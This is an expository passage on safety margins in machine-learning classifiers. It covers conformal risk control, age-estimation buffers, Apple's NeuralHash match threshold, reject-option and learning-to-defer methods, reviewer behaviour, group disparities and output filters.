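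With only 59 cases, the threshold depends entirely on the dangerous case with the lowest score. If a doctor labelled that case wrongly, or if the patient was very unusual, the threshold may be far too low and the false alarms may be overwhelming. Thresholds set this way miss only 1 in 60 dangerous cases on average, or 1.7%, so the designers give up a good deal of specificity to be sure of staying under 5%. More data reduces this loss. With 93 cases the threshold is allowed to miss one of them, and with 1,000 it is allowed to miss 38, an observed rate of 3.8%. The second setting in the earlier example fails this test because it misses more than the one case allowed out of 100. Tong and colleagues offer no comparable guarantee for false alarms, because they make no assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

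### Conformal risk control

Some errors are a matter of degree. A program that outlines a tumour on a scan may find 95% of it or 40% of it, and counting each result as a "miss" or a "catch" loses information. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that allows any measure of loss with a known maximum, B. For a simple miss, the loss is 1 if the system misses the case and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. For the tumour, the loss could be the share of its pixels that the program leaves out.

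The designers first arrange the possible settings from least to most cautious, for example from a high threshold to a low one. They then run the system on *n* labelled calibration cases at each setting and record the average loss. Finally, they choose the least cautious setting at which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × observed loss + B/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is now the target for the average loss. If no setting meets the condition, they use the most cautious one.

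The left-hand side is the average loss over *n* + 1 cases if the system did as badly as possible on one extra case. Someone who knew the loss on all the calibration cases and the next real case could choose the least cautious setting at which the average loss is at most α. The real case is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is also at most α. The designers don't know its loss, so they assume the worst, B. Their setting is therefore at least as cautious, and because the method requires that more caution never increases the loss, the expected loss is still at most α.

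The extra case matters little in a large sample and a great deal in a small one. For a target of 1% and a maximum loss of 1, the results are as follows:

| Calibration cases | Highest observed loss allowed | Simple misses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90% | 9 |
| 200 | 0.505% | 1 |
| 99 | 0 | 0 |

Controlling the miss rate requires at least 99 calibration cases, all of them dangerous. With fewer, even a perfect record on the calibration data is not enough.

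The method isn't excessively cautious either. If the scores vary continuously and the cases are independent, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(*n* + 1). With 1,000 cases and a 1% target, the expected loss is therefore between about 0.8% and 1%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a program that outlines polyps in images of the gut. They set a target of 10% for the share of polyp pixels missed, calibrated on 1,000 images and measured the result on another 781. Over 1,000 random splits of the images, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits missed more than 10%. Part of that spread comes from the limited number of test images, but much of it arises because the method controls the average over many calibrations, not the result of each one.

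Neyman-Pearson classification gives a stronger guarantee than conformal risk control but requires a stricter threshold. With 1,000 dangerous cases in the calibration data and a 1% limit on the miss rate, it allows only 4 misses at 95% confidence, while conformal risk control allows 9. Conformal risk control keeps the miss rate within the limit on average. That is probably good enough for a company that recalibrates many classifiers every week, because thresholds that miss too many cases are offset by others that miss fewer. A hospital that calibrates once and keeps the threshold for three years has more reason to use Neyman-Pearson classification.

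The two errors also can't go into a single loss, because a total of misses and false alarms breaks the rule that more caution never increases the loss. A lower threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. To address this, they replace the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this helps only if the loss almost never rises as caution increases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses of this kind.

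### Larger boxes around railway signals

In object detection, the margin can be visible on the screen. A detector draws a rectangle around each object it finds, often slightly too small or out of place. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) corrects the height and width of the boxes predicted in images taken from a train driver's position, to reach a chosen probability of success. It uses conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s and which conformal risk control generalises.

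In a simple version, the designers measure how many pixels they would have to add to every side of the predicted box for each labelled signal so that it contains the true box. With 99 signals and a target of 90%, they take the 90th smallest distance and add it to every side of each new predicted box. A new signal of the same kind then has at least a 90% probability of lying entirely inside its enlarged box.

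The margin makes the boxes larger, especially for distant signals. Adding 5 pixels on each side increases the area of a nearby signal's 100 by 200 pixel box by 16%, but increases the area of a distant signal's 20 by 40 pixel box by 88%. The program that reads the distant signal's colour then has to deal with almost as much background as signal. Designers can instead make the margin proportional to the box, so that all boxes grow by the same percentage, but this margin may be too small for distant signals if the detector places their boxes less accurately.

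*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) compares two goals for the enlarged boxes. Conformal prediction is meant to capture the whole box in, say, 90% of cases, while conformal risk control is meant to cover at least 90% of the pixels on average. The pixel target usually needs a smaller margin, because a box that cuts off one edge of a signal still covers most of its pixels. But a system that covered nine signals completely and missed the tenth entirely would also average 90%. The pixel target may therefore be a poor measure of safety for a program that has to detect the lamp.

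A margin around a box doesn't help if the detector misses the signal. Designers have to control those misses separately, by lowering the minimum score at which the detector reports an object.

### Conditions on the guarantees

These methods need no assumption about how the classifier works or the shape of the data's distribution, but they do need the calibration cases and future cases to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally probable (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025, *Classification with Reject Option*). If the dangerous cases after release are harder than those in the calibration data, the harder cases would tend to come late in the sequence, so the guarantee would no longer apply. This can happen because the camera, the population or the disease changes, or because people learn how to get past the system. Angelopoulos and colleagues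 describe extensions for changed conditions, but these require some knowledge of how the conditions have changed.

Researchers sometimes claim more than conformal prediction guarantees. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that several earlier papers reported error rates that hold when the system learns the correct answer after every case and updates itself. Most deployed systems are calibrated once, so their error rate depends on which calibration cases they happened to get, and the earlier formulas are approximately right only for large calibration sets.

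A classifier can also have a low average miss rate but work badly for one group. Suppose 5% of dangerous cases come from one group and the classifier misses 10% of them. If it misses 0.53% of the others, its overall miss rate is still 1%. Designers can calibrate each group separately, but each group then needs its own 299 dangerous cases for a 1% cap, or 3,588 for twelve groups of people. If each of the twelve caps has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 46%, so being confident about all twelve at once takes even more data.

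### A buffer of seven years

Shops and websites that must keep out people under 18 increasingly estimate age from a photograph of the face. The estimates are often wrong by several years, so operators commonly let people pass only if their estimated age is 25 or higher, and ask everyone else for another proof of age. This is called a "Challenge 25" policy, and the seven years between 18 and 25 are the buffer. A miss here is a minor who passes, and a false alarm is an adult who has to show a document.

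Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) test such algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*. They call a minor who passes a "false positive", the reverse of the usage here. Their August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. With the test at 25 and photographs taken in US immigration offices, the share of 17-year-olds who passed ranged from 1.9% to 52.2%, with a median of 7.8%. The table shows four of the algorithms. The shares by age are averages over both sexes and six regions of birth, and the last two columns cover ages 18 to 71, weighting each year of age equally.

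| Algorithm | 17-year-olds who pass at 25 | 18-year-olds who pass at 25 | 20-year-olds who pass at 25 | 17-year-olds who pass at 28 | Adults asked for more proof at 25 | Adults asked for more proof at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
| Regula 000 | 2.4% | 4.0% | 12.0% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Yoti 003 | 6.7% | 8.7% | 24.2% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
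| Viante 000 | 37.3% | 45.2% | 69.0% | 9.5% | 3.6% | 10.5% |

Years have a definite meaning, unlike points on a classifier's score scale, but the protection a seven-year buffer provides still varies widely between algorithms. An operator who wants no more than 1% of 17-year-olds to pass could use the Idemia or Regula algorithm with the test set at 28, a ten-year buffer. With Viante's algorithm, the same buffer lets through nearly 10% of 17-year-olds.

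Almost the whole burden of the buffer falls on young adults. With Regula's algorithm and the test at 25, 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds have to show another proof of age. A more accurate algorithm would help them mainly by letting the operator shorten the buffer. With the same buffer, even an algorithm that always estimated the exact age would stop everyone from 18 to 24, which is seven of the 54 years in the adult range, or 13%. Regula's algorithm already stops only 12.6% of adults. Viante's stops far fewer, but mainly because it overestimates the age of young people, including minors.

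The NIST report also combines the ages into one measure of how easily minors get through. Its text says the youngest count for less because 17-year-olds are the most likely to try. But the printed formula gives the youngest the most weight, and the published averages fit the formula, not the text. For Yoti's newest algorithm with the test at 25, the published figure is 1.6%, while the weights described in the text would give about 5.4%. Operators who use this measure to choose a buffer would probably make it too small.

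Pass rates differ widely between groups, which the averages don't show. Innovatrics' newer algorithm let 4.8% of all 17-year-olds pass at 25, but it passed 17% of girls born in East Africa (plus or minus 4 points), 1.4% of girls born in East Asia and none of the tested boys born in Eastern Europe. Poor photographs also make the margin less effective. Yoti's newest algorithm passed 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 on the immigration-office photographs and 19.7% on webcam photographs from border crossings. An operator who calibrated the buffer on good portraits and then relied on customers' phone cameras could see a similar increase.

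Some of the error in age estimates varies from photo to photo, and some is consistent for a given person. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, and Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,991 of these pictures. The estimates varied considerably from one day to the next. They were also almost always too high, by around five years in the first round of tests. A buffer has to cover both kinds of error. A 17-year-old whose estimated age is consistently 26 will pass every time, and one usually estimated at 23 may pass after a few attempts, if the operator allows them. The NIST tests don't cover repeated attempts or deliberate disguise.

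Age estimation is still improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* covers NIST's report of 15 May 2026, in which a Dermalog algorithm had the lowest rate of wrongly passing people in the Challenge 25 test, at 1.7%, with a margin of error of one point. The article does not break that rate down by age, so it can't be compared directly with the figures for 17-year-olds above.

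### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active and changes in usage over time. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. It also applies these restrictions when the model's confidence is low or there is too little information.

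This default is a fairly pure margin against uncertainty. A user about whom the model has no information isn't especially likely to be a child, but gets the teenage version anyway. Adults who have just signed up are presumably among the most affected, because their accounts have little history. The number of adults who get the teenage version also depends on the threshold for "not confident". OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates, so outsiders can't judge how large the margin is.

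Adults whom the model wrongly classifies as under 18 can restore full access with a selfie through Persona, an identity-verification company. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, adds that a prediction can change, so an adult who has used the full version may later get an email saying the account has moved to the version for teenagers. The selfie check makes a wide margin more tolerable, since most adults can correct a false alarm in a minute or two with a photograph. But if the check relies on facial age estimation with its own buffer, most 18-year-olds would probably fail that too, judging by the NIST figures, and would need a document.

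### Apple's thirty matches

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud photo libraries. Apple later abandoned the plan after heavy criticism, but the system's safety margin is unusually well documented. The system would have computed a short code, called a NeuralHash, from each photo and compared it with the codes of known abuse images. Similar pictures should produce the same code, even if one has been cropped or compressed, so two unrelated pictures occasionally match by accident.

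Apple's margin was meant to prevent false alarms, which could expose an innocent person's private photos to a reviewer and lead to a report to the authorities. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* quotes Apple's plan to start human review only after about 30 matches in one account, a threshold that included a "drastic safety margin". Apple promised never to set the threshold below the number of matches needed to keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account to one in a trillion. The margin would also have caused more misses, since an account with 20 known abuse images would have gone unnoticed.

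*Apple to tune CSAM system to keep one-in-a-trillion false positive deactivation threshold* reports that Apple found three false matches in a test on 100 million ordinary images. For its calculation, Apple then assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times the measured rate, and a photo library larger than any that existed. Three matches are too few to measure the rate precisely, but with 95% confidence the true rate for images of the same kind is below 7.8 in 100 million. The assumed rate is still about 13 times that limit, so most of the margin was for the possibility that customers' photos differ from the test images.

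If each photo has a probability *p* of a false match and the errors are independent, the number of false matches in a library of *N* photos follows a binomial distribution. The chance of at least *t* false matches is

Σ C(*N*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *k*), summed from *k* = *t* to *N*

Take a library of one million photos at the assumed rate, so that one false match is expected. The chance of wrongly flagging the account falls very quickly as the threshold rises:

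| Matches required | Chance of wrongly flagging the account |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1 in 9 million |
| 15 | 1 in 3 trillion |
| 30 | about 1 in 10^33 |

A threshold of 15 matches would meet the promise for this library. At the assumed error rate, a threshold of 30 would meet it for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photos.

The estimate of 1 in 10^33 holds only if the errors are independent. People take many pictures of the same child in the same bath or on the same beach, and if one of them matches a code in the database, the others are more likely to match too. As an extreme case, suppose the million photos consist of groups of 30 similar pictures, and either all the pictures in a group match or none do. There are then about 33,000 chances for a whole group to match, each with a probability of one in a million, so the chance of reaching 30 matches is about 3%. Even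 at the error rate Apple measured, it would be about 1 in 1,000.

Real libraries are nowhere near this extreme, but even a little of this clustering would invalidate a figure like one in a trillion. A higher error rate for single photos, which Apple did allow for, has much less effect. Raising the assumed rate from one to six in a million brings the chance for this library to about 1 in 400 billion, which is higher than promised but still tiny.

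The privacy organisation Open Privacy objected that outsiders knew nothing about Apple's test photos except that a small part, about 500,000 images, was pornographic, and that NeuralHash may not treat all kinds of image alike. Apple found no false matches in the pornographic sample, but zero errors in 500,000 images shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below six in a million. The sample was therefore too small to confirm the assumed rate of one in a million for legal pornography, which may be the kind of legal image most likely to cause a false match.

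Apple planned two further checks for accounts that passed the threshold of 30 matches. According to the security blog Educated Guesswork, Apple's servers would have computed a second, different hash, and people would then have reviewed reduced versions of the matching photos. If the second hash made its mistakes on different pictures, it could have caught a cluster of false matches that the threshold let through.

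## What happens when the classifier declines to decide?

When a website estimates from a photograph that a customer is 23 and asks for her passport, it is referring the question to a slower, more reliable check, not classifying her as a child. Abstention of this kind gives a classifier a third option besides letting a case pass and raising an alarm. It usually lowers the error rate among the cases the system still decides. Someone else must handle the remaining cases, however, and the arrangement is safer only if they do so well.

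### When a referral is worth its cost

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for abstaining in 1957, in a paper on machines that read characters, and returned to it in 1970. Let p again be the calibrated probability that a case is dangerous, and let r be the cost of a referral, such as a specialist's time and the patient's wait. The three options then have these expected harms:

| Decision | Expected harm |
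|---|---|
| Let the case pass | p × C_miss |
| Raise an alarm | (1 − p) × C_FA |
| Refer the case | r |

Chow's rule is to refer a case when even the better of the first two decisions does more expected harm than r. Passing is worse than referral if p is above r / C_miss, and an alarm is worse than referral if p is below 1 − r / C_FA. The system should therefore refer a case when

r / C_miss < p < 1 − r / C_FA

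If a miss and a false alarm each have a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of 0.2, the classifier refers cases whose probability of danger is between 0.2 and 0.8. If the loss from a miss rises to 500 and the others stay the same, the range becomes 0.0004 to 0.8, so the system passes a case without referral only if the chance of danger is below 1 in 2,500.

Without the option to refer, the threshold at these costs would be 1/501, or about 0.2%. Referral replaces alarms between 0.2% and 80% and passes between 0.04% and 0.2%. When danger is rare, the second range may contain more cases than the first, even though it is much narrower. The referral band vanishes once a referral costs more than C_miss × C_FA / (C_miss + C_FA), which is 0.5 when both errors cost 1 and 0.998 here.

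Expressing a specialist's time in units of false alarms is awkward, and Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that designers can avoid it. They can instead cap the average harm among the cases the system decides, or set a minimum coverage (the share of cases it decides itself). Under each approach, the best strategy is to work out the expected harm of the system's best decision for every case and refer the cases where that harm is highest, with only the cut-off differing. A clinic that can review 500 of 10,000 scans would refer the 500 with the highest expected harm.

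At a cost ratio of 500, the expected harm of the best decision peaks at almost 1 when the chance of danger is 0.2%. At a 50% chance it is only 0.5, because raising the alarm is clearly right. A clinic with few specialists should therefore refer the 0.2% case first. Many systems instead measure confidence by the probability of the more likely class. That measure gives 99.8% confidence that this case is harmless, so these systems would let it pass.

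### How much accuracy abstention buys

Most research on selective classification, which Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener formalized in 2010, treats all errors as equal. A selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier and a rule for accepting or withholding its answers. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the coverage usually lowers the risk, and a risk-coverage curve plots one against the other. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) showed how to pick a point on this curve for an already trained network. Their method uses labelled cases to find a confidence threshold that keeps the selective risk below a target with a chosen probability, while retaining as much coverage as it can. This guarantee is much like those in Neyman-Pearson classification.

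Suppose a classifier is right on 840 of 1,000 cases. If its confidence scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could answer 840 cases without an error. If it answered 900 cases (90% coverage), it would be right on 840 of them, or 93.3%. If the scores carried no information, it would be right on about 84% of the cases it answered at any coverage, and real classifiers fall between these two extremes.

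Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from the perfect ordering the selective-classification gap. They bound it by a sum of five terms:

gap ≤ noise + approximation + ranking + sampling + (optimisation and shift)

Noise is the error that remains because the input doesn't determine the answer. One test of its effect compared photographs on which human labellers disagreed a great deal with less contested ones. Another added noise to an artificial dataset. In both, more noise meant lower accuracy at a given coverage.

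The approximation term covers errors that a better model would avoid. Larger networks came closer to the ideal than small ones on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on photographs of 196 types of car. The gap from the ideal depends heavily on the task. Averaged over all levels of coverage, it was 0.3 percentage points for a large network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 16.6 points for a small network on the car photographs, even though the small network had special training in when to abstain.

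Ranking error arises when the system accepts the wrong cases. Temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate on CIFAR-100 but barely changed the gap. Scaling keeps the order of the cases when there are two classes, and with three or more it only occasionally swaps two cases, for example when confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 become 0.411 and 0.428. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because the average can rank the cases quite differently.

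The sampling term shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases. The last term covers imperfect training and changed conditions. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on photographs corrupted with blur, noise and simulated weather, and a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital that had contributed no training data. The gap widened in both tests, so abstention became less reliable under changed conditions, where it was most needed.

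The five terms overlap, so they work better as a checklist than as amounts to add up. If approximation means the extra error compared with the best possible rule, noise and approximation already add up to the whole error rate on the accepted cases, and the gap can't be larger than that error rate. The printed formula for approximation also doesn't match its description. It is zero for a classifier that calls every case dangerous, however often that is wrong.

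The finding about temperature scaling also depends on equal costs, and Rabanser and Papernot note that their analysis would need to be extended to cover unequal ones. With a cost ratio of 500, two cases with scores of 0.0005 and 0.6 have expected harms of 0.25 and 0.4 under the best decisions, so the second case has priority for referral. A temperature of 2 changes the scores to 0.022 and 0.55 and the expected harms to 0.98 and 0.45, which gives the first case priority. Calibration can therefore strongly affect which cases are referred in a safety system with a very low threshold.

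### Cases unlike the training data

Suppose a model trained on tumours between 20 and 80 mm wide computes the log-odds of cancer as (width − 50) / 10. It gives a 50 mm tumour a 50% chance of being malignant and an 80 mm tumour a 95% chance. If a nurse types 500 instead of 50, the log-odds are 45 and the predicted probability of cancer is almost 100%, so Chow's rule would not refer the patient. The model's confidence grows with distance from the decision boundary, and a case far outside the training data is often far from the boundary as well.

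*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to abstain. Ambiguity means the classes overlap or the model is too simple to separate them. In either case, more data of the same kind may not help. Novelty means the case is too different from the training examples, perhaps because a sensor has broken, the population has changed or someone has designed the input to mislead the classifier.

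A novelty detector usually ignores the classifier's score. It measures how far a new case lies from the training cases, for instance from its nearest neighbours, and refers the case if the distance is too great. Designers can add this filter in front of an existing classifier without changing the classifier. But a separate filter has no information about where the classifier makes mistakes, so it refers harmless but unusual cases and lets ambiguous ones through if they resemble the training cases. A system that has to catch both unfamiliar and ambiguous cases therefore also needs a check based on the classifier's score.

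*When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* proposes a distance measure that looks similar but works differently. It compares the classifier's output probabilities with the average output for correct predictions of the same class, and defers to a human if the prediction is at least as far from that average as the closest incorrect prediction. The mistyped tumour would easily pass this test, because its output is almost identical to the model's output for an obvious cancer.

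*Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* describes novelty checks as an attractive safeguard in medical imaging, since staff can typically manage a small number of scans by hand. A hospital can set a novelty detector to refer 1% of ordinary scans to staff and confirm that it does, but it can't measure what share of unfamiliar scans the detector will catch, because it has no representative sample of problems that nobody has seen yet.

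### Predicting who will do better

Chow's rule uses the same r for every case, as if the person who takes over never made a mistake. Suppose a specialist misses 2% of the dangerous cases. At a cost ratio of 500, the expected harm of a referral is then

0.2 + 0.02 × 500 × p = 0.2 + 10p

The lower end of the band hardly moves, but the upper end falls from 0.8 to about 0.07. A patient with a 50% chance of cancer should now get an alarm straight away, because even a small risk that the specialist dismisses a real cancer outweighs the harm of a needless procedure.

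Learning to defer is a method for deciding case by case whether to refer a decision to a person. Designers train a second model, the router, on cases for which they know the correct answer, the classifier's answer and the person's answer. The router refers a case if it predicts that the person's advantage over the classifier is large enough to justify the referral. It may therefore leave an ambiguous case to the classifier because specialists also tend to get such cases wrong, and refer a case on which the classifier is fairly confident but specialists are nearly perfect.

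*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) found that a router performs better when it also uses the classifier's uncertainty. In diagnosing fluid around the lungs, this method matched ordinary learning to defer's F1 score of 0.96 while referring 36% of patients instead of 69%. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that a similar system, CoDoC, reduced false alarms in breast screening by 25% in what it described as "hypothetical medical settings".

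*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) uses real human answers, whereas most research on learning to defer simulates them. Its main dataset contains 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read, both with and without help from an AI tool. The study covers 14 possible findings, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture. Because different radiologists had read different images, Sun and colleagues pooled the readings into one average expert. They then compared two routers. One chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, and the other could also choose a radiologist who sees the AI's suggestion.

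| | Accuracy | 
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologist with AI help | 92.3% |
| Router with two options | 92.0% |
| Router with three options | 97.5% |

Ordinary two-way learning to defer brought no improvement. The three-way router did much better and referred only 38% of cases to a radiologist. On two larger datasets, where Sun and colleagues had to simulate the effect of AI help, the three-way router reached 98.8% and 96.9%, compared with 95.0% and 95.3% for the two-way version.

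The 97.5% accuracy figure needs replication. The router did equally well when its only input was the name of the finding, so it could only have been assigning each type of finding to a fixed reader. Five points is a surprisingly large gain for such a coarse rule. The figure is also the best of 40 combinations of method and inputs, all tested on splits of the same 324 images. A gain in accuracy alone also doesn't establish that patients would be safer.

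### What referral does to the reviewer

Sun and colleagues worked from recorded readings, so their radiologists didn't know that a machine had passed them a case. In practice reviewers often do know, and this can change their answers. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with wildlife conservation data. They varied whether people saw the AI's prediction and whether they were told that the AI had deferred. What people were told significantly affected their accuracy, so estimating the accuracy of a human-AI team from separate measurements of each can give the wrong result.

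*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that withholding the AI's prediction partly protected clinicians from being misled when the AI was inaccurate. But clinicians who learned that the AI had abstained made significantly more false-negative errors, perhaps because they took the lack of a warning as a weak sign that nothing was wrong. False negatives are the more harmful kind of error. If this effect raised a specialist's miss rate from 2% to 4%, the upper end of the referral band in the example would fall again, from 7% to under 4%.

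The mix of referred cases also matters. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three kinds of abstaining system to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed one. When the systems referred 10% of all cases, they referred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. This is mostly good for safety, because a person sees many of the dangerous cases, but it also means that reviewers see a very different mix from the one in the clinic.

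Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Smooth galaxies made up 10% of the images for one group, 50% for another and 90% for a third. People recognised 79% of the smooth galaxies when smooth ones were rare, 72% when the mix was even, and only 62% when almost all were smooth. The opposite was expected, since airport screeners, for example, tend to overlook rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people distrust a long run of identical answers, as students do in a multiple-choice exam, and switch when they shouldn't. The participants had no special expertise and got no feedback, so radiologists may behave differently. Telling reviewers that the mix is uneven might help, but the study didn't test this.

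Reviewers also get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with people whose performance changes over time, and cites research from 2010 in which long workdays made radiologists less accurate. If a hospital processes 10,000 scans a day, refers 10% of them, and each review takes three minutes, the reviews take 50 hours a day. That rises to 250 hours if a new type of scanner causes the novelty detector to refer half the scans.

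Designers can partly account for this by raising r as the queue grows. If r rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the band in the example narrows from 0.0004–0.8 to 0.0012–0.4. The system then decides more cases alone, which is reasonable if the queue has grown on an ordinary busy day, but much less so if it has grown because the cases are unfamiliar.

Some decisions can't wait for a person. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 150 metres in the five seconds its driver takes to regain control. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* also cites a test-track experiment that found more pronounced fatigue and mental underload in partly automated driving, so the driver may not be ready to take over. A vehicle therefore needs a fallback of its own, such as slowing down. Other services can fall back on another machine, such as a weaker language model that answers in place of the first. In out-of-hours medicine,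 Sun and colleagues point out that a doctor may be available, but not necessarily one with the right specialty. Both r and the reviewer's error rate can therefore be higher at three in the morning than at noon.

### Unequal gains between groups

Abstention can raise a system's average accuracy while making it less accurate for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested this on five datasets in which models tend to rely on misleading cues. In chest X-rays, for example, fluid around the lungs often appears with the chest tube used to treat it. A model that relies on the tube does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, and doctors may not have diagnosed these patients yet.

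Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell, but the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage often gained little or nothing. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, reducing coverage to 50% raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, where the model had to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell.

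An answer's margin is the model's confidence if the answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the answers with margins near zero. Suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 in group A and on −0.25 in group B. The system then starts to abstain whenever its confidence is below 1.

| | Group A | Group B |
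|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 84% | 40% |
| Accuracy with abstention | 96% | 32% |
| Share of cases the system decides | 52% | 33% |

In group B, the confident answers are wrong more often than the hesitant ones, so removing the hesitant ones raises the error rate among those that remain. Jones and colleagues proved that this happens for a broad family of symmetric curves whenever a group's accuracy starts below 50%. If it starts above 50%, abstention helps the group, but often less than it helps the others.

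The system also refers a larger share of Group B's cases, which helps the group if the reviewers are better than the system but burdens it if referral means a long wait or a demand for more documents. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups. One response is to abstain at the same rate for every group, but equal rates don't ensure equal accuracy. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that balancing usually considers only a few broad groups and overlooks smaller ones. It proposes judging a small subgroup by the evidence from the broader groups it belongs to, and abstaining only where that evidence rules out every consistent prediction.

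Jones and colleagues had more success when they trained models to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst, instead of the average error. These models were about equally accurate across groups before any abstention, and abstention then improved accuracy for the worst group on every dataset. On two datasets, including the chest X-rays, the worst group still gained slightly less than it would have if the system had spread its abstentions evenly. The method requires a group label for every training example, so a hospital that has never recorded which patients had a chest tube can't use it without first labelling its X-rays.

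### Uncertainty as a pretext

An organisation may also want its system to abstain on certain people. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that would rather not serve some group but doesn't want to be seen rejecting them. The lender labels their applications "uncertain" and sends them into a review so tedious that many give up. Its refusal rate and the model's accuracy both look fine.

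Tests of a method called Mirage showed that a model can easily be retrained to give correct answers with artificially low confidence for a chosen group. In a test on loan data, the group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model had two possible answers, and the training target was a 60% probability for the correct one. After retraining, it was right on 93.7% of this group, compared with 93.6% before. Its overall accuracy stayed at about 92%, so an auditor who checked only for errors would not have detected the change.

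However, an auditor can look for the mismatch between 60% confidence and 94% accuracy, which is a calibration error. The lender runs its model on the auditor's reference cases and supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the auditor confirm the calibration result without seeing the model. In the loan test, Mirage raised the average calibration error from 0.009 to 0.029. Untampered image models in the same study had a higher error, about 0.07, so a single limit for all models would not work. The error was easier to spot at the confidence level Mirage had targeted, where it was 0.11.

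For the loan model, each reference case took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication. For a model that predicts age from photographs, each case would take an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes, so an audit with 1,000 photographs would take almost four days. The audit also misses miscalibration if the reference data contain too few people from the affected group. For example, if the auditor doesn't think to include young applicants for home-improvement loans, the calibration looks normal. Failing the audit doesn't prove bad intent, since models built in good faith are often badly calibrated too.

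A calibration audit also cannot detect a lender whose model estimates its uncertainty accurately but whose review process is designed to make applicants give up. An auditor has to follow the referred applicants and record how long they waited and how many got a loan. Rabanser and Papernot recommend that organisations document what happens to deferred cases and report performance separately for sensitive groups, which would give the auditor some initial data.

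## How do output filters catch or block a bad prediction?

If a nurse types 500 instead of 50 for the width of a tumour, the model in the earlier example predicts cancer with almost complete confidence, so a confidence check won't stop the result. A simple output filter that holds back every result with an entered width above 300 mm will stop it, though it adds a minute's delay for the rare patient whose tumour really is that large.

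*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of safety checks for cars, robots and drones, points out that safety specialists can build a filter separately from the team that built the classifier. But a filter can block a correct prediction as well as a wrong one.

### Kinds of filter

The crudest filter removes a label altogether, so the system never reports the object even if the classifier recognises it. This prevents every false alarm for that label, but it also misses every real case.

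A hard rule overrides the prediction under fixed conditions. Ferreira and colleagues describe such a rule for a factory robot that must not run into people. It compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle, so it doesn't need to recognise people. On a road, the same rule would stop a car for every nearby object, even though the car may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle ahead. A better rule needs information about which objects are pedestrians, and that information comes from the classifier the rule is supposed to check.

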